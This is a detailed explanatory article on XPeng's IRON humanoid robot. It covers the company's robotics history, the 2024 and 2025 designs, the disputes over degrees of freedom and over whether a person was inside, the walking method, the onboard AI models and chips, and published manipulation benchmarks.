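# XPeng's IRON humanoid robot: the 2024 debut, the 2025 redesign and the road to production

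## XPeng's robotics programme and the first IRON in November 2024

IRON is an adult-sized, two-legged robot that the Chinese electric carmaker XPeng is developing for work in shops, factories and eventually homes. XPeng presented the first version in Guangzhou on 6 November 2024 and a soft-skinned redesign a year later.

XPeng is a Guangzhou-based carmaker founded in 2014 by He Xiaopeng, its chairman and chief executive. He has drawn openly on Tesla's example and, according to Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025), has admitted that he started XPeng after Tesla opened up its patents. Business Recorder's *Chinese automaker Xpeng touts AI pivot in face of fierce competition* (2026) reported that XPeng now wants to be known as a "physical AI" company, one whose software runs machines such as cars and robots, and no longer just as a carmaker.

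### Why a carmaker builds robots

Self-driving cars and walking robots must both use camera images to work out what is solid and where it is, and both must do so on an onboard computer. XPeng's cars already had software of this kind. TechNode's *Xpeng Tech Day 2023* (2023) described a neural network that reconstructs the barriers and vehicles around a car and predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. At the same event, XPENG (2023) promised to reuse its driving network, its cars' electrical and electronic architecture and its in-house language model in robots.

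Before XPeng had a humanoid to show, He Xiaopeng intended to extend the company's work on autonomous driving and voice control to robots, CnEVPost reported in *Xpeng will build smart robots with same model of building cars* (2021).

The other argument for a carmaker building robots is that it owns factories where it can try them out. Rising labour costs give it a reason to do so, according to KrASIA's *Xpeng Motors unveils PX5 humanoid robot, underlining its vision for the future* (2023). A carmaker also has suppliers and production engineers. In Yicai Global's *Xpeng's Robotics Unit Banks USD900 Million in First Fundraiser*, Gaorong Ventures called this a "solid foundation" for making humanoids in quantity, though as an investor in XPeng's robot unit it has an interest in promoting the business.

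The argument applies to only part of the robot. Cars do not have to balance or pick things up, so building them gave XPeng little help with the robot's balance or hands. For those, it relied on Dogotix, a separate company that it did not fully own until late 2023. XPENG's *Connected Transaction* (2023), the stock exchange filing on the purchase, credits Dogotix with 246 items of intellectual property in fields such as motion control, robot arms, and motor and transmission design.

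### From a rideable pony to PX5

Dogotix, which XPeng presented to the public as XPENG Robotics, began in Shenzhen in 2016 with four-legged robots. The best known was the Little White Dragon, a robot pony for children to ride, which reached its third prototype in September 2021, according to Gasgoo's *XPeng's robot-dedicated affiliate bags over $100 million in Series A round*. He Xiaopeng described it as a low-speed transport robot, and it had sensors like a vehicle's. Electrek's *XPeng goes from four-wheeled EVs to four-legged robots* listed all-round cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

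In mid-2022 XPENG Robotics had more than 300 employees, raised over $100 million and expected intelligent robots to enter households within two years. By autumn 2023 the focus had moved to humanoids. On 29 September XPeng agreed to buy the 74.82% of Dogotix it did not already own for about $99 million, saying it wanted to develop general-purpose humanoid robots. The largest seller was He Xiaopeng, who held 56.83% and abstained from the board's vote. The robotics website CNMRA wrongly dates the acquisition to 2020; the filing shows that XPeng still held only about a quarter of the shares in 2023.

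CNMRA's account of what the unit went through is easier to believe. It mentions a reorganisation, layoffs, executive departures and speculation that XPeng would leave robotics. Dogotix lost 282 million yuan in 2022. XPENG's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction in Relation to the Subscription* (2026) reports a loss of only 87 million for 2024, the year of IRON's debut, and 369 million for 2025. Those figures would fit a unit that shrank and then grew again. However, the later figures come from unaudited management accounts, and the parent company may have paid some of the costs in between.

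XPeng showed its first humanoid, PX5, at its annual technology event on 24 October 2023. PX5 stood about 1.5 metres tall. In XPeng's video it kept its balance when kicked, crossed grass and rocky ground, played football and rode a self-balancing scooter. On stage, a humanoid was "walking gingerly", according to a TechNode photo caption. He Xiaopeng said the team had achieved stable walking after five months of research and development. He expected later models to be taller so they could take longer strides, and he hoped to have robots patrolling factories and selling goods in shops by the next year's event.

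Sources give different ages for the programme, depending on where they start counting. XPENG (2024) described IRON as the product of five years' development, which implies a start in 2019. A year later, Robotics and Automation News (2025) took the figure "more than five years" from the company's press materials, while Electrek, reporting on the same event, wrote that XPeng had worked on robots for seven years. Dogotix itself dates back to 2016. Electrek's seven years expressly include the four-legged robots, and XPeng's five probably do as well, because a humanoid project that old is hard to reconcile with the five months reported for achieving a stable walk. XPeng's vice chairman, Brian Gu, has said he believes the company started on humanoids before Tesla did. This is also hard to reconcile with the five-month figure, which, counted back from PX5's debut, implies a start in May 2023, after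 Tesla introduced its Optimus robot in September 2022. Gu may have had earlier design work in mind.

### The debut of 6 November 2024

XPeng had by then renamed its yearly event AI Day, and it held the 2024 edition at South China University of Technology. IRON shared two hours with a hybrid drive system, a computer chip and a flying car. XPeng's press release gives the robot one short paragraph, with neither height nor weight. Those figures come from CnEVPost's *Xpeng AI Day* (2024), a report from the day of the event: 178 cm and 70 kg, "close to a real person". IRON was thus 28 cm taller than PX5, in line with what He Xiaopeng had announced. (McKay, in *XPENG Unveils Iron Humanoid Robot, Already Operational in EV Factory*, gives 5 feet 8 inches, or 173 cm. This looks like a slip in conversion, as other accounts have 5 feet 10.)

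According to CnEVPost, XPeng said the robot could stand, sit and lie down like a person, walk under the control of a single large neural network, and grasp, hold and place things with its fingers. XPeng also released video from its Guangzhou factory, and Hilotin's *Meet 'Iron'* mentions parts sorting and screw installation among the jobs. Neither report describes IRON doing any such job in front of the audience. XPeng said the robot was already helping to build its P7+ car.

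A robot shown on stage may be teleoperated, meaning that a person steers it from a distance, for instance by wearing sensors so that the machine copies each movement. Companies use teleoperation for live shows and to record examples from which a robot's software can learn. Spectators usually cannot tell a teleoperated robot from one that is choosing its own movements. The most direct statement about how the 2024 IRON was controlled came a year after its debut, when one of these robots gave Electrek a tour of XPeng's headquarters. XPeng said that nobody was teleoperating it and that only its speeches about the products were pre-programmed. Electrek found this plausible but did not report checking it independently.

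IRON saw with what CNMRA calls the Eagle Eye system, which had "720°" sensing. XPENG (2025) repeated the figure in a release the following April and said its autonomous driving technology uses the same system. XPeng did not explain the figure, which can't be a literal field of view because a full circle has 360 degrees. It most likely means a full turn horizontally plus a full turn vertically, a common way of advertising panoramic cameras in China, which would mean that the robot can see in every direction. Even so, 720 degrees is generous, because a full horizontal turn and a half turn from straight down to straight up already cover every direction.

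McKay reports that Brett Adcock, chief executive of the American robot maker Figure AI, accused XPeng of copying the spine and hips of Figure's first robot, a layout that Figure had since dropped. McKay agrees but does not compare the two mechanisms.

### Joints, motors and degrees of freedom

Robot makers like to advertise degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a robot's joints can move. The human elbow, as a hinge, has one, because a single angle describes how far it is bent. The shoulder has three, since the arm can swing forward, lift out to the side or twist about its own length, each without the other two.

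An arm needs at least six degrees of freedom, three to put the hand at any point in space and three to turn it to any angle. PX5's arm had seven, the usual count for a human arm (three at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one for twisting the forearm and two at the wrist). The seventh lets you move your elbow up and down while keeping your palm flat on a table, and a robot can use it to reach around an obstacle.

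Actuators drive the robot's movements. Each combines a motor with gearing that turns the motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong push or turn. A rotary actuator sits in the joint and turns it directly, while a linear actuator extends and retracts a rod to pull on a limb from one side, as the biceps pulls on the forearm. CNMRA reports new linear actuators and miniature finger joints for IRON, with a 20% gain in torque density (turning force for a given mass or volume). It gives no starting value, so the load IRON can carry cannot be calculated from this gain. By contrast, XPeng had stated that the arm of PX5 could carry 3 kg.

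Some degrees of freedom are passive, meaning that the joint can move but no motor drives it, as with a sprung toe that bends under the foot. Two robots with the same advertised number of degrees of freedom can therefore differ considerably in how much of their movement they can control.

The published figures for the hands are hard to compare. PX5's hand had 11 degrees of freedom. CNMRA and McKay both give 15 for the 2024 IRON's hand, which was human-sized and could sense touch. But XPENG's own factsheet on IRON gives 22 "movable" degrees of freedom, the number that CGTN (2025) later reported for the redesigned robot's hand. XPeng either fitted a better hand between the two versions or changed how it counted, and "movable" does not specify how many of the 22 have a motor.

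### The claim of 200 degrees of freedom

XPeng's 2024 press release credits IRON with "more than 60 joints and 200 degrees of freedom". The figure was widely repeated, including in the headline of Hilotin's article. It is implausible because it implies an average of about three degrees of freedom per joint, and most robot joints have only one.

A joint that only rotates has at most three degrees of freedom, as in a ball joint. Sixty ball joints would therefore give

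60 × 3 = 180,

which is already short of 200. The words "more than" leave a small gap in this argument, because 67 ball joints would give 201. But then every joint in the body would have to be a ball joint, knees and knuckles included. Suppose instead that each hand gets its 15 degrees of freedom from 15 simple hinges, and that the joint count includes the hands. Those 30 joints supply 30 degrees of freedom, and the rest of the body has to find 170, for which it would need at least 57 ball joints. That makes 87 joints in all, and nobody describes 87 as "more than 60". In its release of April 2025 XPeng dropped the "more than" and wrote simply of 60 joints and 200 degrees of freedom, which for rotating joints is impossible.

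Counting passive movements does not explain the figure of 200 degrees of freedom either, because geometry limits each joint to three, whether or not it has a motor. To reach 200, XPeng would have to be counting something outside the robot's 60 joints, such as the give in springs or padding, or using its own definition of "degree of freedom". XPeng did not define the term in either release.

CNMRA gives the same robot 62 degrees of freedom, and this figure fits the rest of the description. Engineers usually place three single-axis joints in series, each with its own actuator, rather than build a powered ball joint. Built this way, a robot with "more than 60 joints" has a little over 60 degrees of freedom. The total is also about what a complete humanoid needs. If it includes 15 for each hand, 32 remain for the body. Two arms like PX5's would use 14 of these and two legs with six each would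 use 12, leaving six for the waist and neck, though this division is a guess.

The 2025 redesign also suggests that the 2024 IRON had 62 degrees of freedom rather than 200. CGTN gives the redesigned robot 82. An increase from 62 to 82 would be modest, and better hands could account for most of it, since seven more degrees of freedom in each hand would make up 14 of the extra 20. If the 2024 robot had 200, XPeng would have removed more than half of them within a year and then presented the result as an advance. The figure of 62 comes from one trade website and does not appear in XPeng's 2024 or 2025 releases, but it is still a much better estimate than 200.

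## The 2025 body, its walk and the proof that nobody was inside

XPeng unveiled the redesigned IRON on 5 November 2025, at its AI Day in Guangzhou. The robot is under 1.7 metres tall, shorter than the 2024 version, according to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* (2025), and a soft covering hides most of its machinery. In its press release for the event, XPENG (2025) described the design as "born from within", with a skeleton inside, "bionic muscles" around it and a flexible skin on the outside.

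### Skeleton, muscles and skin

The robot moves using actuators at the joints of its metal skeleton, which XPeng changed most in the trunk. According to XPeng's Australian website, new joints in the shoulders and waist let the robot bend, twist and shrug, and the rebuilt waist serves as a flexible "spine". XPeng does not say how many joints this spine has or which of them have motors. Its engineers also shrank the actuators to fit inside a human-shaped body.

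According to KrASIA's *Was there a person inside Xpeng's robot?*, IRON's muscles are pieces of elastomer, a rubbery material 3D-printed as an open lattice. Xiao Bowen, marketing chief of the elastomer supplier PollyPolymer, told 36Kr, the Chinese outlet whose article KrASIA translated, that such materials mimic the way human muscles contract and stretch. But a lattice of this kind only changes shape when something else moves it, so the muscles probably don't pull on anything. The best evidence comes from XPeng's stage show on 6 November, when staff cut the lattice away from one leg and the robot kept walking, with the motors underneath driving at least that leg.

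The lattice gives the body its shape and softens contact with people. KrASIA adds that elastomer weighs 60–70% less than the same volume of metal and that the open structure lets heat escape. The weight comparison overstates the material's advantage, since a metal robot shell is thin and hollow.

Pape (2025), in *Chinese company Xpeng brings Asimov robots into mass production*, describes the "skin" over the lattice as white fabric. Like the lattice, the skin plays no part in driving the robot. IRON has a curved display instead of a face. The display showed drifting colours at the launch, and XPeng intends to use it for facial expressions. The head also contains microphones.

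The hands were the hardest part to fit into human proportions. Each has 22 degrees of freedom and, XPeng says, the industry's smallest "harmonic joint". The name refers to a harmonic drive, a gear that slows a motor down a great deal in very little space. A motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible toothed ring, pressing the ring's teeth against a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The flexible ring has slightly fewer teeth, so it slips back a little with each turn of the motor. With 200 teeth inside and 202 outside, for example, one turn of the motor moves the joint by

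(202 − 200) / 200 = 1/100 of a turn.

The joint then turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed and, ignoring friction, with a hundred times its torque. XPeng has not published its own gear ratio or the force a finger can exert.

XPeng gives the whole robot 82 degrees of freedom. The two hands account for 44 of them, which leaves 38 for the rest of the body, six more than the estimate of 32 for the 2024 IRON. The extra six would fit the new movements in the shoulders, waist and toes, provided that XPeng counted both robots in the same way. (The total has since changed again: XPENG (2026) gives 76 for the robot that left its new production line in September 2026.)

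### The solid-state battery

XPeng also says that the 2025 IRON is the first humanoid robot with an all-solid-state battery. In an ordinary lithium-ion battery, charged particles travel between the two electrodes through a flammable liquid. A solid-state battery uses a ceramic or a polymer instead, which makes it safer in enclosed spaces, as Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* explains. It could also store more energy for its weight, which would help a robot that has to carry its own battery.

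XPeng has not released enough information to check any of this. Electrek, which attended the launch, noted that the company gave neither the battery's capacity nor its running time. In its press release, XPeng promises "ultra-high energy density" but gives no figure and doesn't name the cell maker. Its September 2026 announcement describes the robot's joints, lattice and chips but does not mention a solid-state battery. The omission doesn't show that XPeng dropped the battery, but the only evidence for it is still what the company said in 2025.

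### How the walk works

A person lands on the heel with the leg nearly straight. The foot rolls flat as weight shifts onto it from the other leg, and the body then passes over the ankle. Next, the heel lifts while the toes stay on the ground, bending the foot at the ball. Finally, the calf drives the ankle to push off, and the toes leave the ground as the leg starts to swing forward.

A foot made of one rigid plate can't do the second half of this properly. Once the heel rises, the robot is standing on the plate's front edge, which gives the ankle very little to push against if the robot starts to tip. The easy solution is to keep the whole sole on the ground until the foot lifts off. But a flat rear foot holds the ankle down, and as the body moves ahead, the leg is soon too short to reach from the hip to the ankle. The robot has to bend its knees to lower its hips, or take shorter steps.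 Many robots do both, which produces a crouching shuffle.

A toe joint lets the heel rise while the front of the foot stays flat, so the foot keeps supporting the robot and the rear leg can reach further. In *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots*, Kim, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk at 1.33 metres per second with and without toes. The version without toes bent its knees more and lifted its legs higher. Toes cut the energy needed to carry a given weight over a given distance by 17.5% and the force of the heel strike by 5%. The robot with toes still used about twice as much energy by this measure as a walking person.

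Those toes had motors, but IRON's apparently do not. EVMagz reported that He Xiaopeng attributed the robot's "light and gentle stride" to passive degrees of freedom at the toes. A passive toe bends because the robot's weight rolls over it. If it contains a spring, bending stores energy, and the spring returns some of it at push-off. *Gastrocnemius and Power Amplifier Soleus Spring-Tendons Achieve Fast Human-like Walking* (2022) describes a robot of about 2 kg whose toe springs work this way and support a third of its weight at their maximum bend of 45 degrees. XPeng hasn't said whether IRON's toes have springs, so they may add a push or only let the foot roll.

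At Waseda University in Tokyo, Kondo, Ogura and colleagues had already combined a passive toe joint with heel-first, toe-last walking in *Emulation of Human Walking by Biped Humanoid Robot* (2008). IRON was also not the only straight-kneed humanoid in 2025. The Chinese company Dobot had shown one that March, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *Firm unveils straight-knee walking robot* (2025).

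IRON probably looked so unlike other robots because of how it moved above the legs. When a person's leg swings forward, it twists the body, and the opposite arm and shoulder swing to cancel the twist. A robot with a stiff trunk can do little of this. IRON's waist can turn and sway, and XPENG says the robot's redesigned arms swing loosely with each step.

XPeng's engineers based this style of walking on recordings of human models on a catwalk, including the sway of the body and the rhythm of the shoulders. A robot's limbs differ from a person's in length and weight, so copying the person's joint angles could make its feet slide or its arms hit its body. A "remapping" algorithm adapted the movements to avoid this. The engineers then used reinforcement learning in simulation, a method in which software tries many variations of a movement and keeps those that score well. For walking, the score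 usually rewards staying upright and close to the recording.

XPeng has not published its scoring rules, the sensor readings that the walking controller uses or the range of gaits it can produce. In its account, XPeng says simulation "greatly improved" the success rate in tests on the real robot, but gives no rate. The account also omits the robot's speed, its energy use and how hard a push it can withstand. The evidence for the walk is therefore what spectators saw, and their impressions differed. Pape found the gait "a little jerky". PC Gamer's *Xpeng CEO demonstrates the company's latest sashaying robot* called it impressively smooth but noted that the stage was completely flat.

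IRON's walk went wrong at least once outside the launch hall. Stuff (2026) reported on a clip from the end of January 2026 in which the robot walks into place at a shopping mall and then malfunctions. It ended up face down after a staff member tried to catch it, according to Rude Vulture (2026), and He Xiaopeng compared the fall to a toddler learning to walk. One fall is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that a robot with a polished gait can still fall.

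### From the catwalk to the scissors

Clips of the walk spread within hours of the launch on Wednesday 5 November, and IRON became one of the top topics on the Chinese social network Weibo. Many viewers were sure they were watching a woman in a suit. KrASIA reported that some thought they could see a human ear under the fabric or the outline of an undergarment on the back. Viewers also remembered Tesla's 2021 announcement of its Optimus robot, when the "robot" on stage was a person in a bodysuit.

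He Xiaopeng answered with a video on the morning of Thursday 6 November. He later said his robotics team "felt quite wronged" and had fetched him early that day to film it, according to *XPENG's Next-Gen IRON Humanoid Needed to Prove It Wasn't Human* (Abhishek, 2025). In the video he unzips the robot's back. City News Service reports that the video showed the lattice muscles, the harmonic joints in the hands, the microphones and some shoulder fittings for transporting the robot. According to KMJournal, he also argued that a bystander could hear the cooling fans and that the hands were the wrong size for a person.

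The video did not end the argument. He Xiaopeng said XPeng repeated the proof in front of an audience because people doubted even footage shot in a single take, according to remarks carried by 勃潺 (2025) in *外媒:人形机器人IRON动作过于逼真引质疑 小鹏发布会现场切开机器人*. At another live event that Thursday evening, staff switched IRON on, cut open the covering of one leg with scissors and had it walk across the stage again. He said they had decided to do this only an hour beforehand and had never before cut into the robot with the power on.

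Several reports say the robot was cut open at AI Day itself. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* places the cutting in the middle of the presentation on 5 November, and Odejide (2025), in *XPeng engineers cut open humanoid robot Iron after it walked on stage*, places it at the robot's live debut. City News Service puts the debut and the cutting on different days, and New Atlas' *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* (2025) puts them 24 hours apart. The later date fits He Xiaopeng's complaint on stage that his team had not slept all night, which he could hardly have made on the evening of the launch, before the accusations had spread. KrASIA makes a different mistake, or at least compresses events, by placing the scissors and the unzipping in the same video.

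Critics called the show an illusion meant to attract investors, according to newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage*. XPeng's shares in Hong Kong closed almost 9% higher on Thursday. The launch and that morning's video may have moved the price, but XPeng cut the robot open only after trading had closed.

### What the demonstrations prove

The unzipped back is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the zip, viewers saw a cream-coloured mesh lattice, which could in principle be padding worn by a person. One New Atlas reader suggested it was a person with a plate of flashing lights on their back. The video also doesn't prove that the robot in it was the one that had walked on stage. The size of the hands is better evidence, since a human hand would not fit inside a mechanical one of the same size, though a doubter could reply that the hands might be gloves.

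Cutting the leg open in front of spectators was much more convincing. PC Gamer describes metal rods and servos (small motors with position control) where the flesh would be. The robot then walked on the exposed leg, which rules out a performer with two ordinary legs.

XPeng had opened only one leg, which did not by itself rule out a human performer with a prosthetic leg. Doubters soon suggested this, and "that's obviously an amputee" was among the first comments under New Atlas' article. The commenter may have been joking, but the logic is sound, because a motorised prosthesis also has metal rods and actuators inside. To answer the objection, XPeng needed to show the trunk, where a person would have to be.

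A few days later, XPeng released a video in which it stripped the robot down to its metal skeleton. Notebookcheck's *XPeng strips down humanoid robot Iron to reveal its high-tech inner workings* covered it on 11 November. Because the video came from XPeng, a determined sceptic could reject it too. But they would have to believe that XPeng built a complete mechanical humanoid for the camera and still hired an amputee to imitate it on stage, which is far less likely than that the robot walked.

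All of this evidence shows what IRON is made of, but almost nothing about who or what was controlling it. A person with a joystick could have been setting its speed and direction while software on the robot kept it balanced, or it could have been following a script of steps and turns fixed in rehearsal. In either case, the scissors would have uncovered the same rods and motors as in a robot that chose its own path. The way XPeng trained the walk doesn't settle the question either, because a controller that has learned to balance through reinforcement learning can still follow commands from an operator or a script.

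The stage walk also did not require the robot to choose anything, since it crossed a flat floor that its handlers knew in advance. The dance that opened the skeleton video was by nature a prepared routine. He Xiaopeng said that IRON had learned it in two hours from recordings of human dancers, but that is a claim about training speed, not independence. A useful test of independence would let a spectator pick the destination or put a chair in the way, with the robot's radio link switched off. In November 2025, newmobility.news noted that XPeng's demonstrations were tightly choreographed and that no raw footage from outside the stage had appeared.

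XPeng says the 2024 IRON walked without a script or a teleoperator when it gave Electrek a showroom tour, which is still the closest thing to an answer. Electrek adds that the robot navigated the showroom with the same neural networks as the company's cars. A showroom tour is a better test than a catwalk because people and objects can get in the way, but XPeng's assurance does not cover the redesigned robot's walk on 5 November.

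### Why XPeng gave it a human form

XPeng could have avoided the dispute by making IRON look more like a machine, but it chose a human form mainly for practical reasons. Shi Xiaoxin, XPeng's robot product director, told reporters that tools and workplaces suit the human body, so a robot needs similar proportions, joints and eyesight to use them (unwire.hk, 2025). Brian Gu has also denied that the human look is an aesthetic choice.

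XPENG's press release also says that "extreme anthropomorphism" makes training data easier to obtain. This is plausible, because the catwalk recordings had to be remapped to a body that differs from a person's, and a smaller difference leaves less to correct. The same would apply to recordings of people handling objects.

He Xiaopeng also argued to reporters that people will find a familiar-looking robot more approachable, and that wider acceptance would let XPeng build more robots and lower the cost of each. In his keynote, he said, "We don't make robots, we make people."

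The practical arguments support human height, reach and hands, but they do not explain breasts, hips or a model's strut. XPeng justifies those features as a matter of customer choice. Its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, compared buying a robot to buying a car and expected customers to choose its sex, hair length and clothing. He also said the soft skin would make the robot feel "warmer and more intimate". XPeng also plans male proportions, and athletic and fuller builds.

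Critics were more interested in the body XPeng had chosen to show first. Tangermann put the words "mega creepy" above his article, *Robotics Company Explains Why Its Terminator-Style Robot Features Prominent Bazongas*, and New Atlas saw a "Hollywood-style template". PC Gamer remarked that many household robots look almost neutral, as if their makers wanted to avoid the question of who usually does the housework, whereas XPeng had picked a distinctly feminine model and then cut it open on stage. Letting buyers order a different body does not answer that criticism, because it is about the model XPeng chose for the launch.

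The acceptance argument also has a weakness, because XPeng offered no study showing that people prefer a robot this humanlike, and the first large public reaction was suspicion. That suspicion brought attention, which is useful to a company planning to put the robot in its showrooms, but attention doesn't show that people are comfortable with IRON at close range.

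## How IRON perceives, decides and uses its hands

When someone asks IRON to put a banana in a basket, the robot must turn the sound into words, find both objects in its camera image, work out that it has to grasp the banana first, and then move an arm and its fingers to drop the banana in. At its launch events, XPeng named the software for these jobs but gave little evidence of how well it works. In September 2026, its robotics unit published two papers that report how often an IRON completed this and similar tasks.

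### Three models for one request

In 2025 XPeng divided the work among three kinds of neural network, which it calls VLM, VLT and VLA. A VLM, or vision-language model, takes in images and text and produces text, so it can identify the banana and answer the person. The 2024 IRON could already talk. XPeng's factsheet says the robot's voice system came from the company's car cockpits.

VLT stands for "Vision – Language – Thinking", according to Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car*. Inspenet's *Next-Gen IRON* describes it as a decision-making system designed specifically for humanoid robots. In the banana task, it would presumably decide the order of the steps. The VLA, or vision-language-action model, then produces the movements. XPeng has not explained what the three models pass to one another, so this division of the task is partly a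 guess from their names.

Electrek reported that conventional VLA models translate what the camera sees into language before generating an action. XPeng claims that its action model, VLA 2.0, skips this step and takes a direct "Vision–Implicit Token–Action" path. A token is a list of numbers that a network processes as one unit. Some tokens stand for words or parts of words, but implicit tokens do not. The network can use them to pass on a banana's position much more precisely than it could with a sentence such as "the banana is left of the basket".

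Leaving out the sentence also reduces the computing needed. T3's *Chinese EV-maker Xpeng reveals plans to have its flying cars* calls this a solid choice for cars and mobile robots, which lack the power and cooling of a data centre.

XPeng exaggerates the contrast with other models, though. Early VLA models did produce movements as if they were text, as Pan, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain in *IronMind*, one of the two XPENG Robotics papers. But many other models already generate continuous movements from a network's internal features, with no sentence in between. VLA 2.0 also still uses language, because the request for the banana arrives in words and something has to match them to the image.

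The training data for VLA 2.0 also came from driving, so it contains almost nothing about grasping objects such as fruit. XPeng used nearly 100 million video clips, which it equates to 65,000 years of human driving. That figure can't be the length of the footage if it means years of continuous driving, because each clip would then last almost six hours.

### What VLA 3.0 changes

On 25 November 2026 XPeng presented its "Turing embodied intelligence architecture", which 杨 (2026) also calls VLA 3.0 in *小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构VLA 3.0*. It has three levels. System 2 interprets the goal and plans, System 1 chooses how to act given the surroundings and the state of the body, and System 0 controls the hardware in real time. With the banana, System 2 would set the goal, System 1 would choose how to reach for and grasp it, and System 0 would keep the motors following that movement. The higher levels receive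 feedback on the body's state and the results of each action, so if the banana slipped, System 1 could try another grasp or System 2 could change the plan.

VLA 3.0 builds on VLA 2.0 instead of replacing it. *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026), from the financial website 东方财富网, describes the second-generation VLA as the basis of System 1. XPeng has mainly changed the arrangement around that model, with a planner above it and a fast controller below. Judging by the descriptions, System 2 seems to take over the jobs of the VLM and the VLT.

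XPeng also announced that the latest VLA 2.0 trains 10 to 12 times faster (Monika, 2026, *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots*). Faster training lets engineers try more versions, but it isn't a measure of how well a robot performs.

### How much computing power IRON has

IRON runs its models on board, using XPeng's own Turing chips. Reports consistently list three chips in the 2025 IRON, but their figures for the chips' combined computing power differ. CGTN's *Chinese EV maker XPENG unveils Next-Gen IRON humanoid at its AI Day* (2025) gives 3,000 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), while Inside China Auto and Electrek give 2,250.

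The lower figure is almost certainly right. At the same event XPeng announced robotaxis with four Turing chips and 3,000 TOPS, which gives

3,000 / 4 = 750 TOPS per chip, and 3 × 750 = 2,250 TOPS for IRON.

Lyu (2026) reports in *XPeng's humanoid robot production line goes live* that the figure was again 2,250 for three chips when the first robot left the production line in September 2026.

In its April 2025 release, XPENG claimed 3,000 TOPS for the 2024 IRON without giving the number of chips. Four Turing chips would produce that total. But XPENG also said in the release that the Turing chip was still due to enter mass production that quarter, so the figure may describe a planned configuration and not the robot shown on stage. CGTN may have carried that figure over to the new robot or taken it from the robotaxis.

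TOPS measures a chip's peak rate of arithmetic, which the chip reaches only if its memory can supply numbers fast enough. XPENG says a Turing chip can run a model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. At one byte each, these take up 30 gigabytes. Running the whole model ten times a second would require reading 300 gigabytes from memory every second, so memory could limit how fast the model runs long before arithmetic does.

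### From the camera image to the fingers

The two papers describe tests on a robot they call IRON-R01 and show how a robot can turn a request into a movement. Neither mentions VLA 2.0 or the Turing chips, and neither shows which model XPeng will ship in the production IRON.

In the first, *XPACE* (Wei, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the network receives recent camera images, the robot's current pose and the words of the instruction. It then predicts the next 16 steps of movement for the wrists, fingers and upper body, together with how the scene will look over the next few moments. To produce a movement, it starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until they form a plausible action.

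Software sends the resulting commands to the robot about ten times a second. While the arm is moving, the network takes in new images and prepares another 16 steps. The software keeps the commands it has already committed to, adds the part of the new plan that extends beyond them, and smooths the transition. IRON therefore doesn't have to pause between movements while the network plans, and a later plan can adjust if the banana rolls.

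The production IRON has more than 1,500 tactile sensing points, according to Monika, but the models in both papers received no touch data. They had to assess a grip from camera images and the position of the hand.

### What XPACE learns from people

Robots learn hand skills most directly from recordings of teleoperated robots, which pair camera images with the robot's commands but are slow and expensive to make. Video of people using their hands is plentiful, but it doesn't contain robot commands.

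Wei and colleagues combined 5,000 hours of human video and robot recordings in four layers. The broadest is everyday first-person video with no movement data beyond the images. The second adds measured hand and wrist positions. The third, a "bridge" layer, contains human video that either shows tasks similar to the robot's or has a similar camera angle and background to its workspace. The top layer consists of recordings from teleoperated IRON robots.

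Predicting future images lets a single network learn from all four kinds of data. It can learn that a banana moves with the hand holding it even from a clip without movement data. When the data include hand positions or robot commands, the network also learns to predict the movement. As training proceeds, recordings from the target robot come to make up most of the data, but some human video stays in until the end.

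Wei and colleagues then gave XPACE and two other models 20 trials at each of three tabletop tasks. XPACE put the banana in the basket in 16 trials, stacked bowls in 15 and poured water from a bottle in 10. Its overall success rate was 68.3%, compared with 40.0% for DreamZero, which also predicts video, and 6.7% for GR00T, a VLA model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. No teleoperated recording showed the robot stacking bowls, which it learned from the human video and the bridge data.

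Pouring accounts for over half of XPACE's lead over DreamZero, which succeeded at it only once. To succeed, the robot only had to tip the bottle past 45 degrees, even if the water didn't land in a glass.

Twenty trials also leave a lot of room for luck. With 10 successes, the standard error of the success rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11.

The result is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 28% to 72%, which is two standard errors either way. A robot with a true rate of 30% would still succeed ten or more times in about 5% of 20-trial sets. The difference from DreamZero at pouring is too large to explain by chance in this way, because a model with a true rate of 30% would score one or none in fewer than 1% of such sets. But 16 and 15 successes are too close to show that IRON is better with bananas than with bowls.

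Another weakness of the comparison is that XPeng's team chose the tasks, trained all three models and ran the trials. All three learned from the same robot recordings and human movements, but only XPACE had an extra stage of training on video alone. The results therefore show that XPeng's combination of network design and training worked better on these tasks, but not whether the design itself is better than DreamZero's.

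A test within XPACE gives cleaner evidence that the human data helps. Wei and colleagues compared the full version with one trained only on robot data. With the human data, success at placing the banana in five fixed positions rose from 50% to 80%. Success at putting a block in a box with a cucumber, a flower and a toy duck nearby rose from 30% to 50%. With 20 trials per version, neither difference is convincing on its own, but the combined result of 26 successes in 40 with the human data and 16 in 40 without it is harder to attribute to chance.

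### Teaching recovery with simulated mistakes

Teleoperators mostly record successful attempts, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover when the robot's hand drifts to the wrong place. For a robot trained on them, one small error can lead further and further from the situations in its training data.

XPACE can produce such examples itself, because the network that predicts future images can also work as a simulator. Given a movement, it generates a video of what the robot's camera would record. Wei and colleagues also trained it on failed attempts, because a simulator trained only on successes might show the banana in the basket even when the hand had missed.

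To make a recovery example, they choose a moment in a successful recording and invent a detour in which the hand moves off course for 8 or 16 steps and then returns to where it was. The simulator generates images for the detour, and real footage supplies the rest of the task. They discard clips in which the scene does not return properly to its starting state, then cut the remaining clips to start at the furthest point of the detour, so that the robot learns to correct the mistake but not to make it.

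These clips made up 8% of the data in a further round of training, which took less than a day. The tests afterwards repeated the banana and bottle tasks but replaced the bowl task with handing a can of cola to a person.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Banana in basket | 16/20 | 18/20 |
| Pouring water | 10/20 | 19/20 |
| Handing over cola | 11/20 | 15/20 |
| All three | 61.7% | 86.7% |

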